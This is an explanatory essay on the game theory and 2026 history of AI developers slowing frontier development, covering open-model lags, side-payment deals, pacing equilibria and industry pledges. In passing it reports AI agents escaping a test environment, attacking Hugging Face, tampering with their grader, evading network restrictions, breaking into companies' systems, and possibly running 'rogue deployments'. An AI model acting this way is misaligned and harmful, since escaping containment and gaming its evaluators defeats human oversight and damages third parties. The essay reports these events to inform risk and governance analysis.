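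Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of about three months in October 2025. By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag had shrunk, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months in 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Because the methods differ, these figures are better evidence that a lag of some months exists than that it is about to vanish. They also compare only public models. As Raschka notes, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and an AGI developer's real lead includes whatever it hasn't released.

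The four-month lag between closed and open models limits what the AGI developer can achieve by pausing alone. If it paused for six months while open developers kept up their pace, anyone with enough hardware might be able to run a model as good as its own before the pause ended. Open developers might also slow down, since some learn from closed models, but the AGI developer couldn't count on that.

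Open releases also threaten the income of the developer seeking AGI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap and capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity, with disastrous effects on frontier companies' profit margins. This has partly begun. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights in August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. But closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That figure predates the current open models, so closed providers' share may have changed since.

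Publishing models also creates safety risks for everyone. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. But open models also help defenders. When an OpenAI model attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open model in its defence because closed models have restrictions on security work. An AGI developer that asks others to delay publication can be sincerely worried about the danger and also be protecting its sales.

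### A bargain with a side payment

Suppose an AGI developer and an open developer negotiate over one year. The AGI developer can pace, which means slowing down enough for safety work to keep up, or it can race. The open developer can hold back its next strong model or release it. These payoffs are invented for illustration, with the AGI developer's first:

| | Open developer holds back | Open developer releases |
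|---|---|---|
| **AGI developer paces** | 3, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **AGI developer races** | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |

The AGI developer prefers to pace only if no release reduces its lead while it does. The open developer earns 2 more by releasing, whatever the AGI developer does. It also earns 1 more when the AGI developer paces, because its models then stay close to the frontier for longer. The open developer therefore releases and the AGI developer races in response. This outcome, with payoffs of 1 and 3, is the only Nash equilibrium.

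If both held back, they would get 3 and 2. The AGI developer would gain 2, but the open developer would lose 1, so this is a deadlock and a mutual promise alone won't end it. The AGI developer would also have to pay the open developer a side payment t. If both value the payment equally, t must be more than 1 for the open developer to gain and less than 2 for the AGI developer to gain.

The deal also has to ensure that neither party gains by cheating. Let d be the time it takes to detect a breach, as a fraction of the year, and suppose both parties go back to racing and releasing once a breach is detected. The AGI developer pays at the end of the year if both have kept the deal.

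An open developer that cheats from the start gets 4 until the AGI developer notices and 3 afterwards, which comes to 4d + 3(1 − d) = 3 + d. If it keeps the deal, it gets 2 + t. Keeping the deal is therefore at least as good as cheating only if t is at least 1 + d.

An AGI developer that cheats from the start gets 2 until the open developer notices and 1 afterwards, which comes to 2d + (1 − d) = 1 + d. If it keeps the deal, it gets 3 − t. So t can be at most 2 − d. (This AGI developer would actually prefer pacing to racing while the open developer holds back. It is tempted to cheat because cheating saves it the payment.)

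Both conditions can hold only if 1 + d ≤ 2 − d, so the detection lag d must be at most half a year. If detection takes longer, no payment would keep both parties honest, although both would still be better off with a deal that held.

The result improves if the AGI developer deposits the payment with a neutral party beforehand and forfeits it by cheating. The developer then gets 1 + d − t if it cheats and 3 − t if it doesn't, so it never gains by cheating. The upper limit on t goes back to 2, the most the deal is worth to the developer.

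| Detection lag | Payment at the end of the year | Payment deposited beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 months | 1.25 to 1.75 | 1.25 to 2 |
| 6 months | 1.5 only | 1.5 to 2 |
| 9 months | No deal | 1.75 to 2 |

A deposit also solves a problem that isn't reflected in the middle column. By the end of the year, the AGI developer has had the full benefit of the open developer's restraint, so it can refuse to pay and keep 3 instead of 3 − t. The parties need the deposit, or some future deal too valuable to lose, unless competition law lets a company pay a rival to keep a product off the market and a court can enforce the payment. The neutral party shouldn't simply give a forfeited deposit to the open developer, because that would reward false accusations.

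The deal is more fragile if the AGI developer likes being the only one racing. If its payoff for racing while the open developer holds back is 4 instead of 2, racing is its better choice whatever the open developer does. Payment at the end of the year then works only if the lag is three months or less, and a deposit works only if the lag is eight months or less. The deal therefore depends heavily on a preference that outsiders can't observe.

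The number of open developers may be a bigger obstacle. Joint restraint is worth 2 to the AGI developer. If two open developers could each publish an equally strong model, and each lost 1 by holding back, compensating them would use up the whole gain. With three, the payments would exceed the gain, so there would be no deal. Several AGI developers could share the cost, but each would be tempted to let the others pay. Payments might also attract new companies that train a strong model mainly to be paid for keeping it closed.

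### Nobody can recall a release

The calculation assumes the same detection lag for both parties, but a release is much easier to notice than a secret training run, which helps the deal. If the lag for a release is zero, a payment of 1 is enough to keep the open developer complying during the year. With payment at the end of the year, the deal can then hold even if detecting secret training takes almost the whole year.

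But a release is permanent. When a company retires a closed model, the applications that depend on it have to move to another model or stop working, as *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out. A business that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can keep using them even if the maker withdraws the model. If the open developer publishes in breach of the deal and later regrets it, it can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have.

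The table covers payoffs only through the end of the year, but published weights remain available, so every follower can start from them in later years too. The AGI developer, by contrast, can lock away a model that it trained in breach of the deal. Its researchers will remember what they learned, but the parties could still repair the agreement. After a release, they would have to negotiate a new one, with the AGI developer in a worse position and possibly unwilling to pay a second time.

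An agreement therefore has to detect a breach by the AGI developer early, which inspectors could do, and prevent a breach by the open developer altogether. To prevent it, the open developer could give an independent body a veto over publication, so that no executive could release the weights alone. Meta has proposed something close to this, with independent directors approving the safety criteria for its releases, but those directors answer to Meta's shareholders and so aren't neutral. Government testing is unlikely to provide a neutral check in the United States. Two sources told Reuters in August 2026 that the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push*.

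If the AGI developer pays the open developer to hold back a release for a year, the open developer can keep training. At the end of the year it may have an even stronger model, and it can ask for more money to keep that one closed. The AGI developer will then have to pay again, unless the deal also limits what the open developer trains.

### What the two could trade

The easiest concession for an open developer to offer is a delay in publishing a model's weights, because some companies already launch models before they publish the weights. Meta, for example, promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Mozilla's ranking of leading models has a separate category for weights that a company has promised but not yet released.

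How much a delay hurts an open developer depends on what other developers do in the meantime. Had Moonshot waited another 90 days to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would have been 154 days behind at release instead of 64. If closed developers had kept racing, customers would have had much better models to choose from by then. Kimi would have lost far less of its appeal if they had slowed down. An AGI developer that slows down therefore already partly compensates the open developer for waiting. The open developer could also publish small models on time and delay only the large ones. Many users might hardly notice, since few can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for it needs at least 64 AI chips.

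The AGI developer could offer computing power. Mistral trained the largest Mistral 3 model on around 3,000 Nvidia chips, so access to a few thousand more would be a serious offer to it. The offer would matter little to Meta, which has a far larger budget, or to Nvidia, which makes the chips. The AGI developer would also have to consider how the chips would be used, because an open developer could use them to train the model it will want payment for next year.

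Access to the AGI developer's own models has a similar drawback. Zuckerberg wants American policy to be friendlier to distillation, which uses the outputs of a powerful model to train a smaller one, and an AGI developer could license its models for that purpose. This would cost it little money, but it would help the open developer catch up, and the AGI developer would be making the deal to protect its lead. For Mistral, access might be worth very little, because its customers want AI that no foreign company can switch off, and an American company could withdraw its service.

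In the invented game, a delay, a slower training schedule and a payment are all measured in the same units, so one party can transfer 1.5 units to the other. Real developers have no common unit. The AGI developer cares about how many months ahead it is and perhaps about the risk of disaster, Alibaba cares about cloud customers, and Mistral's customers care about independence. Money can make up for lost hosting fees, but it is a poor substitute for secure access to AI.

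The parties could still trade, since each side only has to prefer what it gets to what it gives. Enforcing and renewing the deal would be harder. To set a deposit, they have to agree on how much a breach would be worth to the party that commits it. To renew the deal after the frontier has moved, they have to agree on whether six months of delay is still a fair return for the same cut in training. Each side has an incentive to exaggerate its own sacrifice, and neither can easily check the other's claim.

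They could avoid some of this by tying the release date to the frontier instead of the calendar. The open developer might promise, for instance, to publish a model only if a public closed model had reached the same score at least six months earlier. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have had to wait about four more months and Amazon's Ergo about a week. The rule would adjust to a faster or slower frontier without new negotiations, but the parties would have to agree on a test that neither could game.

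A six-month delay might not make a release safe. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, and it could still produce those attacks on Firefox. A delay helps defenders only if they have access to the closed models in the meantime and use them to find and fix the same weaknesses.

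## Two companies that slow down without a contract

In the bargain between an AGI company and an open company, one had to pay the other, and both needed somebody neutral to hold the money. Two companies that are alike may need neither the payment nor the neutral party. If a disaster would ruin both, each has a reason to slow down, provided the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when profit-seeking companies can keep up such restraint without a contract or a regulator. Their paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of making a slowdown possible.

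### When two equal companies would rather slow down

Each company in the model chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A company that races for a year adds 1 to its capability. Safety, which covers everything from alignment research to the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable company's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it is above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both companies' profits for good. Economists call the chance of this per unit of time the hazard. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing AI systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

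Before any disaster, a company earns profits in proportion to

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β, so both companies' profits grow if both race. Take an invented example with α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, and let pacing mean developing at exactly the speed of safety. A company's profits then change by these amounts in a year:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
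|---|---|---|
| **Company paces** | +11% | −5% |
| **Company races** | +42% | +22% |

Both companies would prefer to race if there were no risk of disaster, so that risk is their only reason to slow down.

Suppose the companies are tied and level with safety, the hazard λ is the same at any distance ahead of safety, and both discount the future at rate r. For each unit of profit it earns today, a company expects a total of 1/[r − g(α − β)] if both pace for ever and 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] if both race for ever. Joint pacing is at least as good if

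λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger both companies avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If the hazard rises with distance from safety, the condition has the same form, but λ is now the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value as the rising one.

In the example, joint pacing is better than joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.1 per year. A hazard of 0.2 means an 18 per cent chance of disaster in a year of racing, and a discount rate of 0.7 makes a profit one year away worth about half as much as a profit today. At those values, joint pacing is worth 1.67 years of today's profits and joint racing is worth 1.43.

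### Racing, pacing and the region where both can last

A company that would like both companies to pace still has to decide what to do about a rival that might not. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, each covering every position the companies could be in. Under the racing strategy, a company always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied companies race until they are level with safety and then pace. If they are somewhat ahead of safety, they pause until safety catches up. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself given that the follower is racing, which may mean waiting for the follower.

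The table shows when each strategy is an equilibrium, whatever position the companies start from:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria among the two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for preferring joint pacing. A company that races alone from a tie sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard as if both raced. Its profits are at least as high, because the rival can't go faster than it would if both raced. Each company can therefore secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, and one that prefers this payoff to joint pacing won't stay in a slowdown. If both prefer joint pacing, the prospect of a renewed race is enough to keep them pacing, at least while each can immediately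 see what the other is doing.

The upper cutoff answers a different question: is racing still the best choice against a rival that will race whatever happens? Consider a leader that is level with safety. If it slows down for a while, it avoids the hazard and gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. It gets nothing back from its rival, whereas in a joint slowdown the rival's restraint would be worth (1 − g)β to it. The two cutoffs differ by exactly this amount. (A company that is tied with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down alone, because the rival then sets the frontier and the danger is as great as before.)

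Suppose the leader in the example is half a year of full-speed work ahead and the hazard is 0.2. If it slows to the speed of safety, the follower catches up after a year. If both then pace, slowing down is worth 1.49 years of the leader's current profits. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has to race again without its lead, and slowing down is worth only 1.38. Racing from the start is worth 1.43. So the leader should slow down if it expects the follower to pace after catching up, and race otherwise.

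This is a trust dilemma, so even an unenforceable promise could help. Below the lower cutoff it would be useless, since both companies prefer the race. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate α, β or the hazard from data, so we can't tell from the model which of these situations real developers are in.

Companies that follow the pacing strategy may also end up racing. With the example's numbers, tied companies that are ahead of safety will pause only if safety can catch up within about seven and a half months. If it takes longer, they race permanently, because pausing would mean losing too much growth and spending too long in danger. A leader that is level with safety but more than about ten months of full-speed work ahead of its rival also prefers racing to waiting. Both limits are reasons to start a slowdown early.

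The second limit also makes a near tie look better than it does in the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, because their teams choose a level of safety only once. When companies can watch and respond to each other, a tie is the easiest position from which to slow down, because nobody has to give up a lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another way to deal with a gap, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

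Companies that cooperate don't necessarily choose the safest course, however. Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies can both earn more by taking turns, each waiting while the other races, than by pacing. This is possible when a company's own progress raises its profits fast enough (α greater than r + λ, with a constant hazard between the two cutoffs). The arrangement holds because any breach would start a permanent race, but it exposes everyone to a risk that pacing would avoid.

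### Why faster safety work may leave the race in place

If the hazard is constant, enough safety research would end the race, because both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − g. In the example, with a hazard of 0.2, the racing equilibrium disappears once the pace of safety research exceeds 0.6.

But it's probably more realistic to assume that a small step ahead of safety is less dangerous than a large one. Racing companies pull away from safety at speed 1 − g, so faster safety progress reduces both what they gain from racing and the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard is proportional to the companies' distance ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. With the example's profit and discount rates, racing remains an equilibrium at g = 0.5 if the hazard rises by no more than about 0.47 for each unit of distance.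 At g = 0.9 the limit is about 0.30, and it never falls below 0.25.

Faster safety work never makes a slowdown harder to sustain and usually makes it easier. But it can't be relied on to get two companies to slow down when they already expect each other to race.

### What a rival can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each company sees the other's progress immediately. But real developers often have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits and causes danger only once the company deploys it, which is also when the rival first sees it.

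A company that secretly races during a joint slowdown gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. The rival will then race too, but it can't win back the lost ground, so the cheat keeps its advantage until disaster strikes. The longer the lag, the more tempting this is. Here is the longest lag at which pacing can last in the example with a constant hazard:

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest lag |
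|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | None |
| 0.12 | 11% | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | 8 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | 21 months |
| 0.25 or more | 22% or more | Any lag |

If the lag is longer than this, secrecy turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A few months of secrecy are enough to do so when the hazard is only slightly above the lower cutoff.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. A partial precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models. But any of the four could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, and each could redact information about itself. METR also tried not to invite comparisons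 of the companies' capabilities, which a rival would need to check whether a slowdown was holding. The report came out in May, about two months after the assessment ended, and METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. That schedule might be frequent enough for the fourth row of the table, but not for the second.

METR also judged that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, although the agents couldn't have made these deployments highly robust. An AI system may therefore be dangerous before its developer releases it, which conflicts with the model. A company that cheats in secret would then face the risk before it earns the profits, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive. But its rival would be exposed to a danger it doesn't know about.

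Whether quicker detection is always better depends on whether companies can restart. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that cannot restart once they stop, and a danger that disappears once both have stopped. Each would like to stop only after confirming that the other has. If the companies learn of a stop slowly, racing for ever can be an equilibrium. If they learn of it quickly enough, and each knows that the other is rational, both eventually stop in every equilibrium.

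Each company may also suspect that the other would never stop. If they trust each other very little, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. If they have moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm, because a company then loses less by waiting for confirmation and is tempted not to stop at the same time as the other. Even faster detection helps again, because a company that stops first soon sees how the other responds. When trust is only moderate, a slowdown that either company can reverse therefore looks like a safer first step than a permanent stop.

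### Companies with different profit rates

The two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's main results have the same α and β. Their condition for preferring joint pacing can also be applied to each company separately, although they don't work through such a case themselves. Suppose that g = 0.5, the discount rate is 0.7 and the hazard is a constant 0.2, and that α − β is 0.2 for one company and 0.6 for the other. The values below are simple arithmetic from the formulas above, in years of each company's current profits:

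| | α − β = 0.2 | α − β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard needed to prefer joint pacing | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Value of joint pacing | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| Value of joint racing | 1.43 | 3.33 |

The first company wants both companies to pace, and the second wants both to race. They agree about how dangerous AI is and would suffer the same disaster. They disagree because the second company's profits grow so fast in a race that it accepts the risk.

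Fudenberg and Koh prove, for companies whose profits may differ, that permanent joint pacing can be an equilibrium only if each company prefers it to joint racing at every point. The second company doesn't, so permanent pacing can't last between these two without some further inducement. They may not race at full speed forever, though, since some less strict form of restraint might suit both. The first company prefers joint pacing, but it won't necessarily slow down, because from a tie it can't reduce the danger alone.

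The first company could offer a side payment, but pacing costs the second company 0.83 years of its profits and gains the first only 0.24 years of its own. The first would have to earn more than 3.5 times as much as the second for the payment to be worthwhile, and the companies would again need a contract. Convincing evidence that the hazard was above 0.3 would also persuade the second company. Safety work that advanced faster than two thirds of full speed would do the same, provided that the hazard is constant.

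A large α − β can mean that a company gains a lot from its own progress, or that it loses little from its rival's. The second possibility matters for companies that want different prizes. Keep α at 0.5 and let β shrink towards zero, so that the companies hardly compete. The lower cutoff then rises from 0.1 towards 0.25, where the upper cutoff already is. At a hazard of 0.2, companies with β = 0.3 would like to pace together, while companies that barely affect each other's profits would rather both race. Fierce competitors have more to gain from a truce because each is also spared the harm from the other's progress. A company with a separate market gets only the reduction in danger. (This applies to lost profits and not to enmity, which the model leaves out.)

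### More companies, different beliefs, new entrants

If each new competitor cut into the others' profits, a race among all of them would become less attractive, so the companies would agree more readily that they'd like to slow down. But each would still be tempted to race against rivals that race, and there would be more rivals to watch. Fudenberg and Koh note that the limit on how far companies go in the stopping model holds for any number of companies, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it. This argument requires perfect observation and companies that all trust one another to be rational, and both seem less likely with many companies.

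*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result with a model in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. But the research also suggests that one company can sometimes slow its competitors by credibly committing to more safety and less speed, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A company following Fudenberg and Koh's racing strategy would ignore such a commitment, so the value of committing first depends heavily on how rivals react.

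In that model a company must devote resources to safety, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* safety advances on its own. If companies had to devote resources to it there too, each would benefit from the other's safety research and might leave the work to its rival. Slower development could also slow safety research, for instance if researchers need more capable models to study. In the example, with a hazard of 0.15, a company prefers joint pacing only if safety keeps advancing at 0.25 or faster while both pace. If slowing down more than halved the speed of safety work, the companies would do better to race. They would also have to agree on how far safety has advanced, which everyone in the model can see but real companies can only estimate.

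Pacing depends just as much on the disaster being shared. If one company in the example believes the hazard is 0.05 and its rival believes it is 0.2, the first prefers racing, whatever the true hazard is. An accident that bankrupts only the company responsible might benefit its competitor, in which case neither would have the same reason to hold the other back. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that companies would lose. Companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain.

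In the model, the companies' profits don't change if both pause. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recoup much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A company loses part of this period if it is the only one to delay a finished model, but it loses much less if its rivals slow down too, as with a delayed open release.

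The slowdown depends on nobody else catching up, and Fudenberg and Koh's model has no third company. The developers most likely to catch up are those making open models. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for these models. *How far behind are open models* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on tests whose questions aren't public, and four to six months on public ones. If the two leaders halved their speed while open developers somehow kept up the old pace, a lag of four months would disappear in eight months and a lag of ten months in twenty. After that, an open developer would have the most advanced model, and the two companies could no longer make anyone safer by holding back.

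The pacing strategy is meant to keep working when a follower catches up, because the follower then starts pacing too. But an open developer that earns little from each model and a lot from its spread may have no reason to pace. The two leaders could ask the government to restrict that developer, but critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

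## The attempt of 2026 to slow frontier development

Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to hold back in certain circumstances. Their promises depended on nearly opposite conditions.

### Two earlier promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Presumably OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival met these conditions. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the promise covers only rivals towards which OpenAI feels little enmity, and races against such rivals are already less dangerous.

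It's unclear whether the promise still stands. According to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, it survived OpenAI's restructuring along with the rest of the charter. But index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for anyone.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

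OpenAI would stop if a rival it trusted was ahead, and Anthropic would pause only if it was well ahead itself. If the two were level, neither promise would slow either company down. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down together is easiest when companies are tied. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did too, which would have covered that case.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

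On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not promise to do so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

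The signatories also acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that his company had helped shape the letter's wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and they also tried to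 compromise the system grading them.

Amodei worries that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. That is a reasonable complaint about the date and the scale of the damage, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an account of the attack itself.

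He also tries to explain what anyone would do with the extra time, which earlier proposals for a pause had left open. He argues that AI models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that today's models are capable enough to study, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

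1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

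Amodei insists that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The evaluators come first because nobody could verify a promise about pace without them.

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety concerns.

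Only Altman's reply contained a promise that somebody could later check, and it was about evaluators, not the speed of development. The others gave up nothing by expressing support, so we can't tell from it whether they would prefer a joint slowdown to a race.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered his government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so the title doesn't refer only to AI that greatly exceeds people. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure they don't hack into anything. It also promised to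 have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that this monitoring works, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of all of this.

All four promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company may choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a single testing method.

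A company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI as fast as it liked, provided that its controls worked. This probably explains why companies with such different interests could all sign. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step two weeks after doubting the need for a slowdown. Nvidia gave up little by joining, although a real slowdown could reduce its chip sales.

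### Pauses that nobody had negotiated

While the companies were discussing a joint slowdown, some of them paused parts of their work. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) and work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and applied to training for deployment, while its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, another agent got past network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

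Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies during tests, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In August Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. On 30 November Amodei announced the company's longest delay, which moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

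Nobody would pause in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but OpenAI's pauses are easy to explain without assuming that it was cooperating with its competitors. A company that can't contain its own agents risks lawsuits and angry customers, so it would want to fix the problem even if it had no competitors.

That explanation fits Anthropic's winter delay less well, because Amodei says no incident prompted it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He offers a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he claims, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

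If he is right, restraint brings a reward that the usual payoffs leave out. In the prisoner's dilemma set out at the start, a company whose rival holds back gets 3 for restraint and 4 for racing, and a company whose rival races gets 0 for restraint and 2 for racing. If restraint also earns a reward w, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when w is less than 1. When w is between 1 and 2, it becomes a trust dilemma, because each company prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself too. When w is above 2, each company prefers restraint even if its rival races. The evidence that w is large is mainly Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting, so relying on it would be unwise.

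The delay may also have been too short to threaten Anthropic's lead. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Anthropic also continued its smaller research projects, so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had judged in September that Anthropic was winning the race. A pause from that position is compatible with the condition Anthropic adopted in February.

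Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A one-day rise is weak evidence, especially after a volatile first week of trading.

### A speed limit of 14 days

Along with the delay, Anthropic began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt if the company finds the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all companies at or near the frontier, and to let the responsible agency extend it.

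The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people. If a company reached that stage and needed each new model to build the next, a 14-day wait would limit it to 26 generations a year, however fast the models worked. A 60-day wait would limit it to six, and a 90-day wait to four.

The rule slows development much less when each generation takes longer to build. If a generation takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most about 8 per cent, and less if researchers make progress with older models while they wait. A company could therefore accept Anthropic's version today with little delay, whereas a 90-day wait could add up to 50 per cent. Amodei has asked for a much stricter limit than the one his company is testing, which is understandable if he fears that competitors wouldn't wait too.

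Either version would be hard to enforce. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that outsiders can't tell whether a data centre is building the next model or serving ordinary users. Evaluators inside a company could check which models its researchers are using, so the speed limit depends heavily on Amodei's first step. It also depends on whether the evaluators report their findings outside the company quickly enough for a rival to respond.

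### Who would gain from a slowdown

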